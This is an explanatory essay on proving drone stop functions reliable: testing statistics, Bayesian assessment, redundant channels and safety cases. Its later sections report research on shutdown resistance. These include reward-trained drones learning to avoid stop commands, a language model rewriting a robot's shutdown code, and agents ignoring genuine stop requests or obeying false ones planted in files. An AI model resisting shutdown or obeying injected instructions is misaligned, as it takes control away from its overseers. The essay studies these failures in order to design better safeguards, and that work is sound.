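Civil aviation requires airliner systems to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By comparison, the 100 drones in the first table would fly about 2.9 million hours in ten years. At 0.00001 failures per hour, they would have about 29 failures, which might be tolerable over farmland but not over a city.

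Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no practical amount of testing can establish very low failure rates. They consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. Testing would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

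Developers can repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement using a reliability growth model, but this can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied the method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

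Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause failures most often are found first. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Zhao and colleagues put the share at over 60%. Repairing one of these faults hardly changes the failure rate.

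Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record implies about the next flight. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about the software and considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer gives each rate λ a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀), so high rates lose most of their plausibility. The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over these weights:

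∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When the future period t is as long as the failure-free test t₀, the chance of no failure in that period is one half. A drone that has flown 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has even odds of flying another 1,000 without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of flying another 10,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. One failure during the test lowers the chance of an equally long failure-free run from a half to a quarter.

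This result agrees with the earlier bound, because the observer assigns 95% probability to rates below 3/t₀. Someone who accepts the starting assumption can therefore say that the true rate is probably below the bound. Most assessors know more than this observer, and the first reply to the two papers is that assessors should use what they know.

### Using what the assessor already knows

An assessor may know that the drone's stop function is short, that a team has proved parts of it correct, or that an earlier aircraft used the same code for years. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses such knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results.

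Littlewood and Strigini accept the method but doubt that it can close the gap. In one of their examples, an assessor sees the software run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. To justify that conclusion, the assessor must have given it a 46% chance of doing so before the test began. A development method's good record does not justify much confidence either. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the method's success rate, n successes in n projects give the next project a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten projects.

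Most people also can't justify a complete prior. An assessor may have good reasons to be 80% sure that a drone loses at most 1 stop command in 10,000, yet have no idea how to distribute the other 20% among higher loss rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which lets the assessor state only the part of the prior that the evidence supports. The calculation then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

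For a claim that the drone loses at most 1 command in 1,000, the least favourable prior is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, here 0.0001, and let p be 0.001. The worst case puts all the good probability at ε, where clean tests support it least. It puts all the bad probability just above p, where tests are least likely to expose it. After n successes and no failures, the confidence that the failure probability is at most p is

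θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

| Confidence before testing that at most 1 command in 10,000 fails | Successes needed for 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can therefore save many tests, but in the last row the assessor needs none, because the starting belief already contains the conclusion. The argument then depends entirely on whether the 95% was justified. At the other extreme, an assessor who states no prior belief learns nothing from this method. The least favourable prior is then certainty that the software almost always fails, and no number of successful tests can change it.

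*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) finds the approach most useful when the design gives strong reason, before road tests begin, to expect the vehicle to be safe. A small, separate stop device could meet that condition more easily than a complete autopilot.

Experience from one setting may also be much weaker evidence in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving vehicle moves to a new operating area with fewer difficult situations. There, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area reduce the number needed in the new one by only about 120. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but a drone operator who counted old and new flights equally would be assuming that evidence carries over far better than it does in this example.

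The assessor also needs to know how the software failed. Suppose a log records four failures in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing missed stops from unwanted shutdowns. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious by assuming the worst about the missing details. It is safer to record the type of each failure from the start.

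### Speeding up the tests

Computers can run tests faster than aircraft can fly them. Butler and Finelli found that this helps mainly with software that receives inputs rarely. If a program handles one input a day and a test of that input takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years to reach their one-in-a-billion target. A flight control program handles at least ten inputs a second, so running each test at normal speed saves no time.

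Testing can show a useful level of reliability for a stop function, which is closer to the program with one input a day. If a simulated pause takes 15 seconds, 2,995 of them take about 12 and a half hours, and the 30,000 needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 take just over five days. British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not let designers assume a failure rate lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

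For the autopilot as a whole, computing is less of an obstacle to testing than it was in 1993, when Butler and Finelli assumed that few projects could test more than ten copies. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that the self-driving car company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with 20 million on real roads. A team running 10,000 simulated drones at ten times normal speed could complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. But those hours would not reveal a cause of crashes that the simulator left out, even one that brings down a real drone once in 100,000 hours.

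Testers can also use a simulator to produce dangerous conditions more often than they occur in normal use, then give each failure less weight to compensate. This is called importance sampling. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 stop commands for the drone with the one-millisecond fault and puts half of them in the suspect 20 ms interval. About 25 of these 500 will fail. In normal use only 2% of commands arrive in that interval, so each failure counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.001, which matches the true rate. With 1,000 random commands, the team would expect one failure and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. It would need about 25,000 random commands to expect 25 failures.

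The other 500 commands fall outside the suspect interval and give the team some chance of finding an unexpected fault. The method still depends on knowing how often each condition occurs in real use. The window must also have the same position and width in the simulator as on the real flight controller, which may run at a different speed.

Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator against a limited number of real tests. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. They require at least 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but calculate only about 83%, so the simulator fails. An improved version passes, and 50,000 further simulated scenarios narrow the estimated near-miss rate to between 2.7% and 3.0%. That range accounts only for chance variation within the simulator,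 so the rate on the road could still fall outside it.

The check works in this example because near misses are common. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, five hundred real drone flights would probably contain no failures, and a simulator that predicted none would match them. Zhao and colleagues therefore think that trust in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physical models and how well its developers built it.

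### Relying on two channels

If two stop channels each fail once in 1,000 times and fail independently, both fail together once in a million times. A team could support the 1-in-1,000 figures with 2,995 failure-free tests of each channel, whereas testing the pair directly would take about 3 million tests. The smaller number is enough only if the channels are independent.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with the 27 programs mentioned earlier. Students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those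 of a program they had already checked thoroughly.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times.

Some pairs were much worse. One program failed on 936 tests, and a program from the other university also failed on 325 of them, or 35%. This second program failed on only 0.23% of all tests. A designer who had used it as a backup and assumed that the two programs failed independently would have underestimated how often both would fail by a factor of about 150.

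The programmers made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. The programs passed the acceptance tests despite these faults, which is unsurprising because 200 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%.

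Knight and Leveson acknowledge that the experiment has limits. It covered one problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. It also doesn't show that a second version is useless. Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused some of these critics of misstating what the two had done.

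Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail together even if their programmers share no bad habits, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each of two programs fails in a tenth of those and never in the others. Each program then fails in 0.1% of all situations. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail together in one situation in a million. Instead, they fail together in one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is 100 times as often.

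Even long testing may not reveal that two programs fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and so would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a team could test them for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. Experiments can disprove independence when programs fail fairly often, but they cannot establish it for extremely reliable ones.

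A designer who wants to count a second channel towards a system's reliability needs to know how often it fails when the first has failed. If the first fails at most once in 1,000 times, and the second works in 299 cases in which the first failed, the pair should fail at most once in 100,000. Those 299 cases must represent the first channel's real failures, which are hard to collect because they are rare. A team can switch the first channel off 299 times, but this doesn't show what happens when interference or a bad sensor reading affects both.

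Interest in separate versions has revived because language models have made programs cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But programs from the same model may well contain the same mistakes, so a team would have to count their joint failures as Knight and Leveson did.

### When the calculations no longer apply

All these bounds assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the fleet of 100 drones completes its 300,000 hours without a failure but flies only 3,000 of them in strong wind. The bound is 0.00001 failures per hour for that mixture of weather, but only 3/3,000, or 0.001, for strong wind alone. A customer who flies half the time in strong wind could have a failure rate of about 0.0005 per hour, 50 times the bound for the test flights, without contradicting the test results. *CUBICS* (2026) makes a similar point about self-driving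 cars and estimates failure rates separately for different situations.

The testers must also recognise every failure. If their test oracle catches only half the failures, a run with no reported failure gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

Tests must also be independent of one another, and repeated commands on one flight may not be. Suppose a leftover value in memory disables the stop function after one startup in 20. If a tester starts the drone once and sends 299 stop commands, there is a 95% chance that all will succeed, because the fault can arise only at startup. If the tester restarts the drone before every command, the chance of missing the fault is about one in five million. But restarting every time hides errors that build up over a long flight, so a test plan needs both short and long runs.

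Weather can make failures correlated too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of an aircraft whose control systems come under increasing stress in turbulence. A hundred drones that fly on the same calm day provide less evidence than the same number of independent flight hours would. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even a very slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

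Finally, the software has to stay the same. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour so much that earlier evidence no longer represents it. If the team finds a fault on day 300, it can keep the faulty version and accept a higher bound on the failure rate, or repair the fault and no longer simply count the first 240,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards gives confidence that it did not. A fleet that flies 800 hours a day and receives new software every 30 days collects 24,000 hours on each version. Without other evidence that the updates are harmless, those hours cannot show that the failure rate is below about one in 8,000 hours.

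## Learned controllers and the shutdown command

The autopilot faults described so far were in code that people wrote line by line. Some drones also use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. The network may handle perception, such as recognising people in a camera image. It may also plan the route or control the motors.

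Suppose a team trains a network to judge from a camera image whether the ground below is clear for landing. The team supplies 10,000 photographs labelled "clear" or "occupied", and the computer adjusts the numbers in the network until its answers mostly match the labels. If the network later classes a snow-covered car as clear ground, no single line of code contains the mistake. The team can add pictures of snow-covered cars and train again, but this changes numbers throughout the network and may cause errors on images it used to classify correctly. The retrained network is in effect new software, so the old version's failure-free hours are weaker evidence that it is reliable.

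The team also never wrote down what "clear" means. The labels are the only requirement, so if none of the photographs showed snow, the requirement doesn't cover snow. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), warns that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully through requirements, and that such systems may be sensitive to changes in their surroundings, their data quality and the model itself.

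None of this affects a relay that cuts the motors' power. A runtime assurance monitor also works without insight into the network, provided that the network does not supply its measurements and cannot change it.

A network that refuses risky orders can make it harder to find out whether such a barrier works. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes tests of language models that fly drones by sending commands through a server with its own geofence. One mission orders a flight far beyond the fence. If that mission counts as a success when either the model refuses or the geofence blocks the flight, 123 of the suite's 1,037 trials failed. If it counts as a success only when the model attempts the flight and the geofence blocks it, the failures rise to 172. The model declined the order in the 49 additional trials, so they provide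 no evidence about the geofence. To test the geofence itself, a team should send it the forbidden command directly.

### Two failures that look the same from the ground

A drone may keep flying after a stop command because a defect caused the command to be lost, as can happen with a pause command in PX4. A drone with a learned controller may also keep flying when the command arrives correctly, because the controller acquired behaviour in training that works against it.

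Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. The drone tries many actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Suppose a delivery drone earns 1 for each parcel it delivers and can choose between two routes. On the open route, its crew stops 30% of flights, for instance because a helicopter is near. On the valley route, hills block the radio, so no stop command gets through, but the detour reduces the reward by 0.1. If a stopped flight earns nothing, the open route earns 0.7 on average and the valley route 0.9, so the drone learns to fly through the valley without needing any concept of a stop command.

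Paying the drone for stopped flights can correct the bias, but the amount matters.

| Reward for a stopped flight | Average on the open route | Average in the valley | What the drone learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | To avoid being stopped |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.90 | To take the open route |
| 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.90 | To take the open route and get itself stopped if it can, because a stop earns more than a delivery |

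After the valley flights, an investigator who traced the stop command from the ground station to the motors would wrongly blame the radio, because the drone's log would show that the command never arrived. A relay station in the valley would restore the link, but with further training the drone might find another blind spot. To check whether the stop commands caused the detour, engineers can retrain the drone in a simulator without them. If it then prefers the open route, it had learned to avoid that route because of the stops.

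If the command reaches the drone, engineers can repeat it in simulation while varying how much reward the drone can still earn. A message-handling defect should cause about as many failures before the parcel is delivered as after, whereas learned resistance should be more common before delivery.

### Teaching an agent to disregard interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

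Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as part of its task. When somebody interrupts the robot, it follows a separate set of rules, such as "stop moving" or "go back inside". An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of what follows. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Suppose half the trips end with a fetched box, which earns 1, and half with a forced return, which earns nothing. Q-learning values going outside at 1, because the best next action is to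 fetch the box. Sarsa values it at the average, 0.5, and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa can be repaired by having an interrupted agent update its estimate with the action it would have chosen instead of the one imposed on it.

The proofs for these methods assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A drone that has crashed can't reach any other situation, so training in real flight breaks the assumption of reachability. The proofs also guarantee good behaviour only in the long run.

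The agent must also sometimes ignore the stop button while it is learning, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place may never learn what lies beyond it. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong propose, the probability of obeying after t steps is 1 − c/log(t), where c is at most 1. With c at 1 and ten decisions a second, a drone would ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps, or 28 hours of flight. A smaller c lowers this figure but slows the learning. The sensible course is to train the agent in a simulator, where an ignored command hurts nobody, and then freeze the network so that every stop command can take effect in real flight.

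Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. These methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly, and engineers often use them to train flight controllers. A safely interruptible drone may also fail to save battery for a long hold, because it plans as if nobody will interrupt it.

### The off-switch game

A different approach is to design a robot that has an incentive to leave its off switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that is designed to maximise value for a person but is uncertain what that person values. The robot can take an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

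A person who knows U and chooses rationally will allow the action only when it does good. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E denotes the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

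Suppose an inspection drone is about to cross a road, and it believes that crossing has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Crossing at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Waiting for an operator who never errs is worth 9, because the operator prevents the bad crossings. The next table shows what happens as the drone becomes more confident that crossing is good. It also shows the operator error rate, assumed to be the same for good and bad crossings, above which the drone expects to do better by bypassing the operator.

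| Chance that crossing is harmful, as the drone sees it | Value of crossing at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Operator error rate above which bypassing looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 5% |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Any error at all |

A controller is sometimes right to bypass its operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a drone's controller can also assign high confidence to a wrong estimate. If a frozen position estimate places the drone inside its geofence, the controller has no basis for deferring to an operator who can see that the drone is outside.

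The original analysis of human error assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that people's mistakes decrease, according to a particular formula, as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and gives a solution for any distribution of beliefs and errors. The basic game also has no penalty for waiting, whereas a hovering drone drains its battery. The game gives designers a reason to make a controller uncertain about its task, but a drone still needs a stop mechanism that works when the controller is certain.

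### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton described a thought experiment in which an artificially intelligent US Air Force drone killed its operator. The story spread as an account of a real simulation, but no such test took place. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Losey and Demarest, 2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who said the service had not conducted any such simulations and the remarks were probably taken out of context. The imagined drone has the same kind of incentive as the delivery drone in the valley, but a thought experiment can't show how often real systems behave this way.

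### Experiments with language models

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes tests of a robot dog that patrolled a room under the control of a language model. The model received images from the dog's camera, and pressing a large button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. In three of ten physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, the model acted to prevent the shutdown after the camera showed a person pressing the button, for instance by changing the code that handled the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

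With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result also depended on the robot's design, which let the model alter the shutdown code. If the button had cut the motors' power through a separate circuit, the model could not have prevented the shutdown by changing code.

The main objection is that unclear instructions may have caused the resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines an earlier, software-only Palisade experiment. The researchers concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when they made clear that shutdown took priority. Palisade's simulated robot still showed some resistance despite explicit instructions, so clearer wording may not be enough in every setting. *Revisiting the shutdown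 problem* (2026) questions whether resistance in some current tests shows that future systems will resist when the result would be catastrophic.

An order can also be ambiguous because the model can't tell who sent it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models a way to check a stop request's digital signature. They ran 63,000 tests, inserting stop requests at ten points in recorded sessions of programming and other computer work. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases. The highest rate for any single model in one set was 11.7%. Some models continued even after the check confirmed that the request was genuine, and gave finishing the task as the reason.

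The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In some of these, they hid a false stop order in a file or query result that the model would read while working. The table shows both kinds of error on the same tasks.

| Model | Did not stop for a genuine request | Stopped for a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
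| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Designers of radio-controlled stops have to balance the same two errors, missed stops and unwanted shutdowns. Models that obeyed genuine requests tended to obey false ones too, although DeepSeek did fairly well on both. Adding the signature check cut Fable 5's failures on genuine requests in these tasks from 23% to zero and Qwen's from 47.5% to 11.7%. The check works much like a coded command, which lets a radio receiver reject other people's transmissions.

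The tests involved software agents, and in the two sets based on standard benchmarks the researchers did not execute the models' commands, so the rates can't be applied to drones. The results are still useful for planning drone tests. Without the signature check, 77% of the failures were silent: the model continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay. A ground station that waits for a refusal message would miss such a failure, but an alarm based on the drone's movement could catch it. In one set of tasks, the failure rate rose from 0.3% for stop commands sent early in the session to 1.2% for those sent near the end, while in another it peaked around the middle. Testers should therefore send stop commands throughout a mission, including just before the drone completes it.

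### A drone that no command could reach

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), the wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer but no radio antennas. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, and its software chose the exact target near the end of the flight. The drone failed to get around an apartment building and hit a wall.

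DroneXL points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chooses its own targets, because a much simpler drone can fly to coordinates entered before launch. The stronger evidence is the computer's unencrypted memory, which Ukrainian officials said contained terrain images for navigation and code specifying which objects to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. The two articles do not independently confirm each other, because both draw on one New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officers, outside experts and the team that examined the wreckage.

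If this account is right, the drone had no way to receive commands, so nobody could have stopped it by radio after launch, even if its software worked perfectly. Without a radio link, it could not have had a lost-link failsafe either. Only something on board, such as a timer or a geofence, could have ended the flight early, and the published accounts mention neither. Leaving out the receiver protects a drone from jamming and false radio commands, but its operators can't call off an attack if they see people near the target.

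### Aviation guidance on learned components

Engineers normally show that aviation software is safe by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They cannot do this for a neural network whose requirement is a set of examples. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's first document from SAE International, analysed why existing standards cannot be reliably used for artificial intelligence. In August 2025, the two bodies were aiming to publish the committee's planned standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, in June 2026.

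EASA classifies artificial intelligence in aviation by how much humans are involved. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it acts under human oversight. At Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time, which would include many uses of autonomous drones. EASA published its proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover Levels 1 and 2, including systems trained on labelled or unlabelled data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

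EASA later drafted a version of its Concept Paper, a guidance document, that addresses reinforcement learning and explores Level 3, and opened a ten-week consultation on it on 3 June 2026. In its framework, EASA also asks for a workable human role that includes override and recovery, and warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. EUROCAE scheduled a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Until such guidance is final, a manufacturer whose drone was trained by reinforcement learning will have to agree with its regulator on what evidence is enough.

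## Accepting a drone for flight, and again after each update

Somebody has to decide whether a drone may fly near people, and usually signs for that decision. The signer may be a chief test pilot, a manager at the operating company or an inspector at an aviation authority. Few signers have written the software or can repeat every test, so they depend on documents, a few demonstrations and answers to the questions they think to ask.

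### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that must hold for the evidence to support it. The claim should be specific enough to check. For example, a team could claim that its survey drone, flying at up to 12 metres per second over a quarry, will come down outside the cleared area at most once in 100,000 flying hours.

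| Statement | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The drone goes out of control at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 flying hours without a loss of control | Same software and settings, similar weather |
| The separate stop fails at most once in 100 times | 299 stops in a row without a failure | The tests resemble real emergencies |
| A stopped drone lands inside the cleared area | Calculated falls and measured reaction times | The crew respects the limits on wind, height and speed |
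| Nothing that causes a loss of control also disables the stop | A list of shared parts, and a test with each one disabled | The list is complete |

The first two rates multiply to once in 100,000 hours only if the third and fourth statements are true, and the fourth is often the hardest to support.

When the Airspeeder flew away at Goodwood, it had a three-volume safety case covering operations, systems and risks, as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had required. The AAIB found that the safety case gave the aircraft's maximum weight as 67 kg in one section and 95 kg in others. The safety case also described compulsory Australian certification requirements in eight areas, including avionics, the data link and flight testing. Australia's regulator told the AAIB that it had not specifically assessed the aircraft or identified any certification requirements for it.

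CAA staff had tried to check with the Australians, who wanted the company's permission before releasing any information. The CAA then relied on what the company had supplied. Its staff noticed that the aircraft lacked recovery systems and that the risk assessment was not detailed enough, and asked for changes. The company submitted its final version on 3 July 2019. The CAA approved the flights that day without meeting the company or inspecting the aircraft, which flew away the next day.

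A signer can expose many weak safety cases with a few questions:

- Which aircraft, software version and settings does the evidence describe, and are they the ones that will fly?
- Who watched each test, and where is the record?
- Which single failure would make the claim false?
- Do the weights, speeds and distances agree throughout the documents?
- Which tests failed, and what did the team change afterwards? A case that lists only successes may have left out the failures.
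- What has happened to the aircraft since the team wrote the case?

### Testing the stop function

Starting with the cheapest tests makes sense because a fault found on a bench costs less than one found in flight. The team should remove the propellers or tie the drone down whenever the motors might run.

| Test | What the team does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| On the bench | Runs the motors, sends the stop command and measures how long they take to lose power | Bad wiring, a slow relay, motors that follow their last instruction |
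| In the airframe | Repeats the test with every radio, camera and computer on board switched on | Interference, a shielded antenna |
| At the edge of range | Takes the drone to the greatest planned distance, turns it in every direction and sends the command at reduced power | Blind spots, too little margin |
| In every mode | Sends each stop command from each controller in each mode, with the real flight controller in simulated flight | Commands that the software ignores or refuses |
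| With the autopilot hung | Freezes the program while the motors are running, then sends the command | A stop that secretly depends on the autopilot |
| With the link jammed | Blocks the radio signal and watches what the drone does | Missed stops, false stops, a late lost-link response |

If a stop command works at the greatest planned distance on a quarter of full transmitter power, it reaches about twice that distance at full power, because range in open air grows with the square root of the power. The Airspeeder's crew never measured this margin for its kill switch.

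Testing the stop commands in every mode takes the longest. A drone with three controllers and ten modes has 30 combinations to test for each command, and checking each controller in one mode covers only three of them. The full test also needs simulated flight, because a command such as disarm may work only on the ground.

Engineers can make the autopilot hang by halting its processor with a debugging tool or by loading a test version that enters an endless loop. They should also freeze the position controller alone, since a watchdog may not detect a partial freeze.

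A team must check that radio interference neither blocks every way of stopping the drone nor triggers an unwanted shutdown. Jamming a radio link in the open is illegal in Britain and the United States without special authority, so the team can run the test in a shielded room, or connect the transmitter and receiver by cable and add noise to the signal.

The last step is to stop the drone in flight over empty ground. This usually damages the aircraft, so teams can repeat it only a few times. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2023), the European guidance on parachutes, indicates what regulators accept. According to sUAS News' *What is your type* (2023), 30 activations on the ground and two flight tests in a representative configuration are enough for some parachute systems. After any failure, the manufacturer must find the root cause, correct it and start again. With 95% confidence,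 30 successes in a row rule out only failure probabilities above about 9.5%, so the signer also needs evidence about the design.

### Faults that develop between tests

A stop device can break without anybody noticing, because crews hardly ever use it. Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, and the crew tests the device every T hours and repairs any fault. At time t after a test, the probability that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises steadily from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, so its average is

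λT/2.

If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, the average probability of failure on demand is about half the hidden-fault rate multiplied by the time between tests. With 0.0001 hidden faults per hour, a test every 100 hours gives 0.005, or one failed stop in 200. A test every hour gives 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

These figures apply only to faults that the test can reveal. Suppose it reveals a proportion c of them, and the rest remain until the crew replaces the device after L hours. The average becomes

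cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

If an hourly test reveals 90% of faults and the crew replaces the device after 1,000 hours, the result is 0.000045 + 0.005, or about 0.005. This is about the same as with a complete test every 100 hours. Testing every half hour would hardly help, but a test that revealed 99% of faults would reduce the result to about 0.00055. A quick check that a relay clicks, for example, can miss faults because it does not show whether the radio signal would reach the device from the far end of the site.

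The formula describes parts that break over time. A mistake present in the software from the start has no such failure rate. The crew can find it on the first run of a test that triggers it, but a test that doesn't trigger it will not reveal it, however many times they repeat it.

### The update at White Waltham

On 2 April 2024, a crew at White Waltham Airfield in Berkshire was testing a software update for the Malloy T005, a 4.5 kg multicopter still in development. The update let the drone track and follow objects by sight in its automatic mode. When the pilot selected this mode, the drone climbed and veered left. He shouted "kill, kill, kill" and tried to terminate the flight from his main controller, but nothing happened. He then used his backup controller, which terminated the flight about ten seconds after the throttle surged. About a second later, the drone hit a parked aircraft. It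 damaged two aircraft and injured nobody.

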